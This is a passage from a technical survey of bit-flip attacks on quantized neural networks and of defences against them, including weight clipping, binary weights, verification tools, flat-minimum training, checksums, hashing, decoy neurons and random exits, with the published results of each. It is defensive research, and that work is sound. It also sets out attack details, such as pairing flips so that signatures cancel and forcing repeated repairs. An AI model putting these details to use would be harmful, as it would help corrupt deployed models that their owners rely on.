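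| TinyImageNet, clipping | 37.42% | 54.47% | 82.94% | 96.37% | 99.47% |
| TinyImageNet, clipping and RandBET | 42.30% | 58.11% | 76.74% | 99.94% | 99.51% |
| TinyImageNet, clipping and AdvBET | 37.83% | 52.91% | 61.06% | 97.73% | 99.58% |

On MNIST, RandBET is much less robust than AdvBET beyond 80 flips, even though it trains with a fifth of all bits flipped, and clipping alone hardly helps. The two methods' similar results on CIFAR-10 therefore do not hold in general. Stutz and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters, since the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network contains a larger share of the weights. On TinyImageNet, every training method fails by 240 flips, and RandBET lowers accuracy by more than five points before any attack.

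On TinyImageNet, the RandBET network had a higher error with 240 flips than with 320. An attacker allowed 320 flips can choose to make only 240, so the attack did not always find the worst set, and all these figures are lower limits on what an attacker could do. The older progressive bit search makes RandBET look more robust, because it needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the CIFAR-10 network above 90 percent error.

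The attacks in these tests were all meant to ruin accuracy, and they flipped bits only in the stored integers. The results may not apply to backdoor attacks, which work only if most answers stay correct, or to flips in the ranges that set a layer's scale.

### Weights with a single bit

Binary weights take the idea behind clipping to its limit. Each weight is one bit that selects +s or −s, where s is the layer's scale, so all weights in a layer have the same magnitude. A flip changes a weight by only twice that magnitude, whereas flipping the top bit of a typical 8-bit weight can change it by many times its magnitude.

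He, Rakin and colleagues proposed binary weights as a defence in 2020, and progressive bit search needed 541 flips to break their binary ResNet-20. The defence didn't last long. The search had looked for flips that raised the loss on the correct answers. The later T-BFA attack instead looked for flips that moved all images into one chosen class. Rakin and colleagues compared three versions of the network on CIFAR-10:

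| Weights | Accuracy before | Flips to send every image to one class | Flips to send one class to another, sparing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.9% | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit, pulled towards two values in training | 91.3% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Binary | 88.2% | 35.5 | 16 |

Binary weights lower accuracy by 3.7 points and still make the attack about seven times as hard, though 35 flips is far fewer than 541. The milder version in the middle row, which He and colleagues also proposed, gives almost no protection against the first kind of attack.

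The original test did not find the easiest way to reduce accuracy to chance. Even on the 8-bit network, Rakin and colleagues needed 28 flips when they raised the loss but only four when they targeted one class. More than 90 percent of the flips in the one-class attack were in the last layer, where each group of weights feeds a single class score. Fully protecting that layer didn't stop the attack, which then needed fewer than 30 extra flips in other layers.

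Two-bit weights give a similar benefit to one-bit weights. In a separate test, an attack needed 37.6 flips against a 2-bit ResNet-20 with 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 4.4 against a 4-bit version and 6.0 against an 8-bit version. With only two bits, a large weight can't differ much from the rest, which may explain why resistance improves so sharply between 4 and 2 bits.

RA-BNN, a 2021 successor to the binary defence, also makes the values passed between layers binary, and it widens the network to recover the lost accuracy. The history of its predecessor suggests testing such a network against attacks that target one class as well as against progressive bit search.

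### What a proof can cover

Tests only show how a network copes with the attacks someone has tried. For random errors, Stutz and colleagues could go further with a statistical bound. They test n images with l random patterns of flips and calculate the average error. With probability 1 − δ, the true error exceeds that average by less than

√( ln((n + 1)/δ) / n ) × (√l + √n) / √l

With a million error patterns and 99 percent confidence, the margin is 4.1 points for 10,000 images and 1.7 points for 100,000. The bound holds for any random errors, as long as the patterns in the test come from the same distribution as those on the chip. It doesn't cover an attacker's bit flips, which don't come from that distribution.

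Other proofs cover every possible change up to a certain size. The 2020 paper by Stutz and colleagues cites work by Weng and colleagues from the same year, which certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same if each weight changes by no more than some amount d. This kind of certificate is poorly suited to bit-flip attacks because it covers small changes to every weight, whereas an attack makes large changes to a few. In an 8-bit layer with a scale of 0.01, a certificate for d = 0.04 covers one flip per weight in the bits worth 1, 2 and 4, even if every weight has a flip at once. Covering a single flip in the top bit would require d = 1.28, and the certificate would then also have to hold when all the weights change by that much together, which no useful network could satisfy.

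Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool for those large changes. It asks whether an attacker who may flip up to n bits in any one weight or bias can change the network's answer for a given input, or for any input close to it. The check has three stages:

1. For each weight, work out the lowest and highest values that the permitted flips can produce, with separate intervals for positive and negative values.
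2. Follow these intervals through the network to get limits on every class score. If the correct class stays ahead in all cases, the weight is safe. If not, split the intervals into smaller ones and try again.
3. Hand the weights that remain in doubt to an exact solver, which either proves them safe or returns a flip that breaks the network.

The intervals in stage 2 can contain values that no flip produces, so this stage may fail to clear a safe weight but never clears a dangerous one. Handling all the flips of a weight together is faster. On 8-bit networks, the first two stages took 14.8 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for checking each combination of flips separately.

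Zhang and colleagues ran the complete check on small digit classifiers with three or five hidden layers of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. In one setting, with 8-bit weights and a single flipped bit, they checked 20 images on each of six networks. The tool proved 51 of the 120 cases safe and found a damaging flip in the other 69. They also tested ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Of 165 checks with up to four flips in one weight, 14 ended in a proof, 133 found a damaging flip, and 18 ran past the one-hour limit. On average, between 98 and 99.9 percent of the weights and biases were safe, but a single unsafe one is enough for an attack. Developers can use the list of dangerous weights to decide which ones to guard.

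The one-hour limit left more checks unsettled when layers had 100 neurons each. The tool settled 326 of 360 checks on a network with three such layers and 306 of 360 on one with five. The largest networks in the study had 5,120 hidden neurons, and on those Zhang and colleagues checked only a random sample of the weights in each layer.

The tool's tests were much more limited than the attacks in the earlier sections. They allowed changes to only one weight at a time, while progressive bit search breaks a ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, with about a dozen flips in different weights. Each of the tool's results also applies to only one image. For now, a developer can prove useful properties of a small controller, but not of a photograph classifier.

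### Larger models and transformers

None of these experiments used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, but some of the lessons should carry over. Transformers normally calculate new normalization averages for each input, so they avoid the weakness that batch normalization causes. The results on clipping are less certain to apply. Clipping works because it forces the network to spread its calculations over more weights as it learns, so clipping the weights of a finished model would not have the same effect. A developer would have to train with the limit in place, and RandBET would double the computation needed for that training.

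Clipping also doesn't address the outlier channels in language models. It would reduce the change a bit flip makes to a weight on such a channel, but the channel's large input would still multiply that change.

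## Does training toward flat minima protect against bit flips?

RandBET and AdvBET inject bit errors during training, so the developer has to know how the finished network will store its weights. A more general approach is to look for weights that can change a little, for whatever reason, without raising the loss much. Researchers call such a solution a flat minimum and its opposite a sharp one. Several training methods already aim for flat minima, because the resulting networks are often more accurate on new data. If flatness also protected against bit flips, developers could get that protection from a standard method. However, these methods prepare a network for small changes to all its weights, whereas a bit-flip attack makes large changes to a few.

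### Measuring flatness

The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the Hessian gives the rate at which those slopes change. The Hessian is a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Its diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature of the loss along weight i alone. If each weight i changes by δ_i, then

rise in loss ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

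where g_i is the gradient. Training ends with the gradient close to zero, so the second term then matters most, and small Hessian entries mean a flat minimum. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries, and researchers work with summaries instead. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is proportional to the average curvature over all directions.

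In the three-weight network used earlier to test gradient estimates, flipping the top bit of weight a raised the loss by 1.33, but the gradient alone predicted a rise of 0.59. The second derivative for a is 0.71 and the flip moves a by 1.28, so curvature adds ½ × 0.71 × 1.28², or 0.58, which brings the estimate to about 1.2. For weight b, the gradient and second derivative are both zero. The loss is flat near b's current value, yet flipping b's top bit raised the loss the most of the three.

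### Why flatness should help against random errors

Suppose that the errors in different weights are independent and average about zero. The products δ_i δ_j for different weights then average zero too, and only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ × Σ H_ii × (mean squared error of weight i)

For an 8-bit weight in which each bit flips with a small probability p, the factor of 21,845 introduced earlier gives a mean squared error of

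21,845 × p × scale²

Real flips shrink every weight towards zero by a fraction of about 2p on average, so the mean change isn't exactly zero, but this matters little when p is small.

According to the formula, halving the curvature helps as much as halving the bit error rate. Halving a layer's scale helps as much as quartering the bit error rate, provided the curvature stays the same, because the scale is squared.

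The formula is less reliable than it looks. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 0.5, which gives a scale of 0.0039, and the bit error rate is one in a million. The root-mean-square error is about 0.0006 per weight, but no weight moves by that much. Among a million weights, about eight have a flipped bit, and one of those weights changes by 0.5. Noise that moved every weight by 0.0006 would have the same mean squared error, and the Hessian would predict its effect well. But the Hessian may predict the effect of the single large change badly, as it did for weight b.

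### Sharpness-aware minimization

The best-known method for finding flat minima is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed to improve accuracy on new data. Its objective is

minimize over w: the highest loss L(w + ε) over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here w stands for all the weights, and ‖ε‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares over all weights. The radius ρ sets how far the changed weights may lie from the current ones. Finding the true maximum in every training step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step along the gradient:

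ε = ρ × g / ‖g‖

SAM then calculates the gradient at w + ε and uses it to update the original weights. If a network has two weights with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient's length is 0.5, so a radius of 0.05 makes ε 0.03 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second. Each training step needs two gradient calculations, as in RandBET.

The highest loss within the radius is, to first order, L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM works much like a penalty on the length of the gradient g.

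On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the test error of a wide ResNet from 2.2 to 1.6 percent, even though Foret and colleagues gave the networks trained without SAM up to twice as many passes through the data. They chose the radius by testing six values between 0.01 and 0.5, and they recommend 0.05 as a default.

### How far a flip moves the weights

The radius of 0.05 applies to all the weights together. Spread evenly over 11 million weights, it allows each one to change by 0.000015, about a 260th of the 8-bit step in a layer whose weights reach 0.5. The next table compares the radius with bit flips, assuming that every layer has this range:

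| Change to the stored weights | Distance moved | Multiple of SAM's radius |
|---|---|---|
| One flip of the lowest bit | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| One flip of the bit worth 8 | 0.031 | 0.6 |
| One flip of the top bit | 0.504 | 10 |
| 13 flips of top bits | 1.8 | 36 |
| 100 flips of random bits | about 2.1 | 41 |

A single flip stays within the radius only if it hits one of the four lowest bits, which attackers have no reason to choose. The gap between flip size and radius is far larger with floating-point weights, because flipping the top exponent bit can turn 0.002 into about 10^36.

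The damage from bit flips depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. Rakin and colleagues ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 with a median of 13 chosen flips, while 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the 13 were all top bits, the two sets of flips moved the weights about equally far, so the direction of the change made the difference. SAM prepares the network for a harmful direction, but it finds that direction from the local gradient, which can miss the most damaging large changes. Its step also changes almost every weight slightly, whereas an attack changes very few. AdvBET comes closer to a real attack by searching among actual bit flips, but it takes several times as much computation.

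Adaptive SAM, a 2021 variant, measures each change relative to the size of the weight:

‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ, with the one-step change ε_i = ρ × w_i² g_i / √(Σ w_j² g_j²)

Large weights are therefore allowed to move further than small ones. A top-bit flip falls outside the radius of 0.5 that is common on CIFAR-10. The flip moves a stored integer by 128, and in the usual scheme no integer exceeds 127 in magnitude, so the relative change is always more than 1. It is just above 1 for the largest weight in a layer and about 10 for a weight one tenth as large. Mordido, Chandar and Leduc-Primeau (2022), in *Sharpness-Aware Training for Accurate Inference on Noisy DNN Accelerators*, tried radii up to 2.0 and usually got the best results with 0.5 or 1.0.

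### The same network with a different sharpness

Adaptive SAM's relative measure also addresses an older objection to sharpness. In a network with ReLU layers, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but can greatly change the measured sharpness.

Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight u, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight v. For an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, the squared-error loss is (uv − 1)² as long as u is positive. Both of the following settings reach zero loss:

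| Setting | Curvature along u (2v²) | Curvature along v (2u²) | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| u = 10, v = 0.1 | 0.02 | 200 | 200.02 |

The second network is 50 times as sharp as the first when measured by the trace, although the two compute the same function. They are also equally vulnerable to bit flips if each layer has its own quantization scale. In the second network, a flip changes u ten times as much, but v then multiplies the error by a tenth.

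The formula for expected damage accounts for this correctly. From the first setting to the second, the curvature along u falls by a factor of 100 and the squared scale of its layer rises by the same factor, so their product stays the same. To predict damage from flips, a developer should therefore multiply each layer's trace by its squared scale before adding up the layers. The plain trace and SAM's radius both leave out the scale, so training could in principle improve either one without making the network safer.

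### Tests with analog noise

Most evidence in favour of flat minima comes from research on analog chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The conductance is never exact, so every weight is slightly wrong. Mordido and colleagues simulated this by multiplying each weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4. At 0.4, a weight is typically off by 40 percent of its size, less than half the smallest relative change that flipping a top bit can cause.

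The experiments covered three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. At every noise level, some version of SAM or adaptive SAM beat all the networks trained without either, including those that used weight clipping or injected noise. Some of the winning versions also used clipping or injected noise. The accuracy a network lost to noise correlated strongly with its sharpness, as defined in adaptive SAM.

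The advantage was smaller in a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ImageNet. In a simulation based on measurements of a million real memory cells, neither SAM method was competitive on that network by itself. Adaptive SAM combined with injected noise gave the best result. Batch normalization averages were recalculated with the noisy weights in all the networks. Stutz and colleagues found that this step alone removes most of the damage from random bit flips in such networks, so the results may not hold for a network that keeps its old averages.

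A study from Sandia National Laboratories tested how the benefit changes with the size of the errors. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and added random noise to every weight. They set the noise level as a fraction of the largest weight in the same filter, a group of weights that produces one output channel. The table gives test accuracy, with the best training setting for each noise level:

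| Noise level | Ordinary training | SAM | Training with random weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 81.15% | 78.96% |
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 79.12% | 77.65% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.82% | 76.26% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 66.51% | 71.04% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 53.61% | 61.36% |

SAM is the best method when the noise is small, but it falls well behind training with random noise when the noise is large. A larger radius didn't close the gap. At the highest noise level, a radius of 0.2 gave the 53.61 percent in the table, and a radius of 0.8 gave 19.02 percent. Jacobson and colleagues found that this happens because a large radius quickly moves the weights into a flat region where the gradient is tiny, and training stalls there before the loss is low.

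Gradually increasing the radius during training raised accuracy at the highest noise level to 60.24 percent for SAM and 65.27 percent for random-noise training. Simulations of two real types of analog memory showed the same pattern. On the more precise type, SAM reached 80.28 percent with a constant radius and random-noise training reached 78.95 percent. On the other type, whose errors were about ten times as large, SAM reached 68.42 percent and random-noise training reached 73.96 percent.

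For 8-bit weights, the formula for mean squared error converts these noise levels into bit error rates. A level of 0.02 corresponds to flipping about 0.03 percent of the bits, and 0.07 to about 0.36 percent. The comparison favors SAM, because analog noise spreads its error evenly over all the weights, while real flips concentrate the same squared error in a few large changes. Even so, SAM loses its lead at an error rate below 0.2 percent, well under the 1 percent that RandBET handles.

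### Tests with bit flips

Pranto and colleagues compared SAM with other training methods on actual flips. They trained a small MNIST network with 21,840 weights in 32-bit floating point and flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. Besides SAM, they tested AdaHessian, which uses second derivatives to set the size of each training step, and HERO, which aims to make networks tolerate small, bounded changes in their weights. Their own method, Hessian-aware training, penalizes the trace directly:

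| Training method | Accuracy | Erratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.73% | 10,544 |
| AdaHessian | 98.88% | 10,473 |
| SAM | 97.15% | 10,621 |
| HERO | 98.27% | 10,274 |
| Hessian-aware training | 98.66% | 8,482 |

After training with SAM, 48.63 percent of the weights were erratic, compared with 48.27 percent after ordinary training. HERO helped only slightly, although it was the method designed to handle weight changes. Penalizing the trace reduced the share of erratic weights to 38.83 percent.

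The SAM result is weak evidence that flatness doesn't help, because SAM doesn't seem to have made this network flatter. Averaged over five MNIST networks, the measured trace was 134 with SAM and 124 without it, and the standard deviations were more than half the averages. SAM usually raises accuracy, but here it lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which suggests poor tuning. The paper and its appendix list learning rates and batch sizes but no radius for SAM. Another possible explanation is that SAM settled in a sharp minimum, which *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves can happen even when a flat one exists.

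### Penalizing the Hessian trace

Hessian-aware training adds an estimate of the trace to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × estimated trace

Calculating the trace exactly would require the curvature along every weight. Hutchinson's method estimates it by drawing a random vector v, with each entry either +1 or −1, and calculating vᵀHv, which needs only two rounds of differentiation. For a Hessian with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3. Their average is 5, the true trace, because the off-diagonal entries cancel. To keep training stable, Pranto and colleagues apply the penalty only when the curvature is higher than before.

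The method lowered the average trace from 124 to 87 on MNIST and from 3,809 to 2,730 on CIFAR-10. If all layers had the same scale, the CIFAR-10 reduction would do as much good against random flips as a 28 percent lower bit error rate. The share of erratic weights fell in all five networks:

| Network | Dataset | Erratic, ordinary training | Erratic, Hessian-aware | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
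| Small network | MNIST | 48.27% | 38.83% | 98.73% → 98.66% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 46.57% | 34.59% | 99.61% → 98.91% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 40.12% | 33.6% | 92.43% → 93.68% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 43.35% | 36.59% | 76.13% → 75.09% |
| DeiT-tiny, a transformer | ImageNet | 43.67% | 36.84% | 72.19% → 71.93% |

These reductions hardly matter to an attacker. An attacker who flips the top exponent bits of random weights in the CIFAR-10 network would need about 3.0 tries on average, instead of 2.5, to hit an erratic one.

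Flatness may not be the reason for the improvement either. Most erratic flips change the top exponent bit and multiply a small weight by 2^128, moving it far outside the region where the Hessian describes the loss. Pranto and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Their ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks used plain gradient descent with momentum, while the Hessian-aware ones used RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They report no network trained with RMSProp but without the penalty, so the effects of the optimizer and the penalty can't be separated.

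The ImageNet results raise the same doubt. To save time, the team calculated the trace only for the last layer of ResNet50 while fine-tuning the whole network. Yet the share of erratic weights fell about as much in the convolutional layers (from 38.23 to 32.19 percent) as in the fully connected part (from 37.59 to 32.18 percent). The comparison network was the downloaded original with no fine-tuning, so the extra training may have caused part of the drop.

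The penalty relates more clearly to small changes across all weights, such as those from quantization. Quantizing the CIFAR-10 network to 4 bits lowered its accuracy from 92.53 to 88.01 percent after ordinary training, but only from 92.36 to 90.26 percent after Hessian-aware training. LeNet's 4-bit accuracy was lower with the penalty, at 97.37 percent compared with 98.70 percent after ordinary training.

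Pranto and colleagues also ran progressive bit search on two ImageNet networks. With Hessian-aware training, the attack needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce ResNet18's accuracy to 0.1 percent, and 29 instead of 11 for ResNet50. These are the most encouraging results for the method because progressive bit search is a real attack and the number of flips needed more than doubled.

However, these flip counts are single numbers with no spread, and the count depends heavily on which images the attacker uses. When Park and colleagues ran the same search 50 times on ordinary networks, ResNet-50 needed between 2 and 30 flips, a range that includes 29. ResNet-18 needed 5 to 15, so its rise to 31 is less likely to be due to chance. The binary-weight defence also looked strong against progressive bit search until a different attack broke it with far fewer flips.

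Training takes much longer when the penalty covers the whole network. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 342 seconds instead of 36. With the penalty limited to the last layer, an epoch for ResNet50 on ImageNet took about 19 percent longer than usual.

### A retest with 8-bit weights

In October 2026, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, retrained several published defences and attacked them all in the same way. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights and estimated the damage from flipping a weight's top bit as

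damage = size of the weight's gradient × 128 × scale of its layer

Researchers set a damage threshold that 1 percent of the weights in an ordinary network exceeded, then counted how many weights exceeded it after each kind of training. With Hessian-aware training, 1.01 percent did. Ten flips chosen by progressive bit search reduced accuracy to 44 percent in the Hessian-aware network and 41 percent in the ordinary one. After 25 flips, both networks had 11 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

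That 3-point difference is probably noise, because another ordinary ResNet-18, from a separate training run in the same study, kept 86 percent accuracy after ten flips. The retest also used only ten epochs of Hessian-aware fine-tuning, while Pranto and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 90. The retest therefore neither supports nor refutes the ImageNet results.

Rahaman and Bhunia didn't test SAM. The closest thing they tried was a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which resembles SAM's objective to a first approximation. They compared it with the two parts of their own method, LEAN. One part lowers the gradients of the most sensitive weights, and the other pulls in the largest weights of each layer, which shrinks the layer's scale and with it the jump from every flip. To see whether the estimated damage was real, they also flipped the top bits of individual weights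 and measured the loss:

| Fine-tuning | Weights above the threshold | Rise in loss per flip, 100 worst weights | Accuracy after 10 flips | After 25 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0.031 | 41% | 11% |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 0.64% | 0.026 | 47% | 10% |
| Lower gradients, strong setting | 0.35% | 0.031 | 26% | 10% |
| Smaller jumps | 0.13% | 0.012 | 79% | 25% |
| Smaller jumps and lower gradients | 0.11% | 0.009 | 81% | 36% |

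Penalizing the gradient's length barely helped, and a stronger penalty cut ordinary accuracy to 88 percent. Strongly lowering the steepest gradients cut the estimated number of dangerous weights to about a third, but flipping the worst ones did as much damage as before. The slope was gentler at the trained weights, but the effect of moving a weight by half its range had not changed. A defence that flattens the loss should therefore have to pass a test with real flips, not just a measurement of gradients or curvature.

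Shrinking the jumps was more effective. It halved the average jump and cut the damage from the worst flips by about 60 percent, with no loss of accuracy. WCAT, an earlier method that also narrows each layer's range, kept 80 percent accuracy after 10 flips and 48 percent after 25. Stutz and colleagues likewise got most of their protection against random flips from clipping the weights.

Most of these figures come from single training runs, and results can vary widely between runs, as they did for the two ordinary networks. The direct measurements of damage are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the sequence of flips in one attack. Smaller jumps don't stop an attacker who keeps flipping bits. After 100 chosen flips, every network without error correction in the comparison had 13 percent accuracy or less.

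## Detecting and repairing corrupted weights at run time

A run-time defence checks the weights in memory for corruption. Training can make each flip less harmful, but it doesn't restore the corrupted weights. Before deployment, the owner calculates a short summary of the intact weights and stores it where the attacker can't write. While the network runs, a program or circuit recalculates the summary from the weights in memory and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the owner can repair the weights, reload them or stop the network.

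### Checksums for small groups of weights

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed their check around the flips that progressive bit search chooses. They ran the search 100 times on each of two 8-bit classifiers, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. A check that covers only the top bits can therefore catch most of these flips.

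RADAR divides each layer into groups of G weights and adds up the stored integers in each group. It keeps two bits of the total M as the group's signature:

S_A = floor(M / 256) mod 2

S_B = floor(M / 128) mod 2

Here floor rounds down, and mod 2 gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions leave M unchanged, so the signature stays the same.

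An attacker could exploit this by pairing the flips, so RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to negate before adding. The table shows a group of four weights and a key that negates the second and third:

| Flipped top bits | Stored weights | Plain sum and signature (S_A S_B) | Sum and signature with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37, −12, 5, 20 | 50, 00 | 64, 00 |
| First weight | −91, −12, 5, 20 | −78, 11 | −64, 11 |
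| First and second | −91, 116, 5, 20 | 50, 00 (missed) | −192, 10 |
| First and third | −91, −12, −123, 20 | −206, 10 | 64, 00 (missed) |

About half of all pairs of flips still cancel out with a random key, but an attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell which ones. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, so the flips an attacker chooses rarely fall in the same group. The spacing between these weights can be kept secret. With this spacing, RADAR caught about 95% of flips in ResNet-18 even when the groups were large.

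To repair a group that fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero. This works because most trained weights are close to zero anyway, so losing a few does less harm than keeping one that is far too large. Larger groups need fewer signatures, but each repair then discards more intact weights. After ten chosen flips, the results were:

| Network | Group size | Signature storage | Accuracy: intact → attacked → repaired |
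|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 8.2 KB | 90.15% → 18.01% → 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | about 4 KB | 90.15% → 18.01% → 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | about 2 KB | 90.15% → 18.01% → 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | about 22 KB | 69.79% → 0.18% → 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | about 11 KB | 69.79% → 0.18% → 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 5.6 KB | 69.79% → 0.18% → 60.69% |

The approximate storage figures follow from the two bits per group. The paper's abstract gives a repaired accuracy above 69 percent for ResNet-18, but none of the detailed results are that high.

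In a simulation of an eight-core processor, the check slowed ResNet-18 by 1.8 percent with groups of 512 weights, and ResNet-20 by 5.3 percent with groups of 8. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard code for catching accidental errors in data, slowed them by 9.7 and 27 percent respectively and needed several times as much storage.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the key or the spacing. This attacker added ten more flips to cancel out the first ten. Detection dropped sharply when the groups consisted of neighbouring weights, but hardly changed when the weights were spread out. The attacker can also flip the bits worth 64 instead of the top bits, which changes the signature only about half the time. This attack needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and adding a third bit to the signature catches these flips.

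RADAR doesn't test an attacker who exploits its repair. One easily detected flip makes the network discard up to 512 weights, so an attacker could degrade it by triggering many repairs. RADAR also leaves biases and other high-precision numbers unprotected. Abumandour and colleagues, whose attack targets these numbers, say most defences do the same.

### Hashing every bit

A cryptographic hash turns any amount of data into a short digest, often 32 bytes long. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry* that it is extremely hard to find two inputs with the same digest, or an input that produces a given digest. Even an attacker who knows how the hash works therefore can't feasibly choose flips that escape it. The hash can cover biases and scale factors as well as weights. It doesn't locate the error, but a separate digest for each layer narrows the search. Repair requires a clean copy of the corrupted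 data.

The drawback of hashing is that it is slow. On an ordinary processor, Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. That is about 0.25 gigabytes per second if the weights have 32 bits. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates a faster rate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or 18 to 36 seconds per model. At these speeds, a 16-gigabyte model would take between 6 and 65 seconds, which is too long to repeat for every answer.

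Sentry hashes models up to 269 times as fast by using the GPU. It hashes many blocks in parallel, then combines their digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Hashing the whole model still requires reading every weight once, which for most models is about as much memory traffic as generating a token.

Developers usually hash a model when they load it. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on computers in many places, each machine that generates text hashes the weights it downloads and discards them if the hash is wrong. Sentry's protection also ends once the model is in GPU memory, where a Rowhammer attack begins.

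*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that checks the weights every time the chip reads them. It checks 4-bit weights in units of 512. While quantizing the model, the developer adjusts the lowest bits of some weights so that each unit contains a 36-bit check calculated with a secret key. Each group of 32 units also has a 16-byte tag. The circuit sits between the memory and the processor, checks each unit as it arrives, and lets no result leave the chip until the tag matches.

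Hiding the checks in the weights raised perplexity by less than 0.4 percent on average. Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41 percent longer, compared with 1.95 percent for a similar design with separate check codes. An attacker who controls all the memory outside the chip still lacks the key and has a negligible chance of forging a tag. These figures come from simulations, and owners can't add the circuit to existing GPUs. An attacker could also shut the model down, because the circuit locks a key after 64 failed checks. Qi and colleagues exclude such attacks from their goals.

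### Decoy neurons

Checking every weight takes time, and a defender can't easily predict which ones an attacker will choose, because progressive bit search picks different bits for different sample images. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) deliberately create weak points and guard only those. They choose a few neurons, double each one's output, and halve the weights that multiply it.

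Suppose a neuron outputs 3 and the next weight is 0.4, so their product is 1.2. The defense doubles the output to 6 and halves the weight to 0.2, which leaves the product unchanged. A bit flip that moves the weight by 1.28 now shifts the result by 7.68 instead of 3.84. The weight's gradient also doubles, so the attacker's search is more likely to pick it. The defense uses a checksum to detect changes to these decoy weights and restores any that change from clean copies in protected memory.

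Liu and colleagues ran each attack 50 times on six image and speech networks, and the checksum detected the attack in every run. Repair brought accuracy to within three points of the original in 90 percent of the runs with progressive bit search and 85 percent of those with DeepHammer. The defence added 1 to 10 percent to the running time, and the decoys lowered accuracy by up to two points.

They also tested attackers who know about the decoys but not where they are. Some avoided the weights with the steepest gradients, some avoided the most active neurons, and others ran the search many times and avoided the neurons it kept selecting. The checksum still detected every attack, but the repair success rate fell to between 75 and 82 percent.

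An attacker who knows the exact locations can avoid the decoys. To counter this, Liu and colleagues turned every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy and made some others less sensitive. The informed attacker then needed between 82 and 243 flips to ruin ResNet-20, up from 14. Keeping the locations secret may be difficult if the original network is public, because an attacker who can read the deployed weights could look for the halved ones.

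### Exits chosen at random

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) limits the effect of flips without detecting them, so it needs no stored reference. It attaches a small classifier, called an exit, to each hidden layer so that the network can answer before reaching the last layer. For each input, the network picks three to five exits at random and uses the first whose confidence is high enough. Flips in the last layer then have no effect on most answers. To prepare the exits for flips in earlier layers, the developer also trains them on the outputs of a damaged copy of the network.

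The defence targets backdoors and attacks on single images. The table shows the success rates of three such attacks, each limited to 50 flips, across eight combinations of network and dataset:

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 64–100% | 10–36% | 27–58% |
| Single-image attack by Bai and colleagues | 52–100% | 0.3–20% | 10–61% |
| ProFlip | 77–99% | 16–34% | 26–44% |

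The adaptive attacker knew everything about the defence except the random draws and targeted all the exits together. A 40 percent success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can resubmit the same image, because the defence draws new exits each time.

Aegis reduced accuracy by up to two percentage points and increased the size of a ResNet-32 from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. It roughly halved the average running time on two small computers, because most inputs left the network early.

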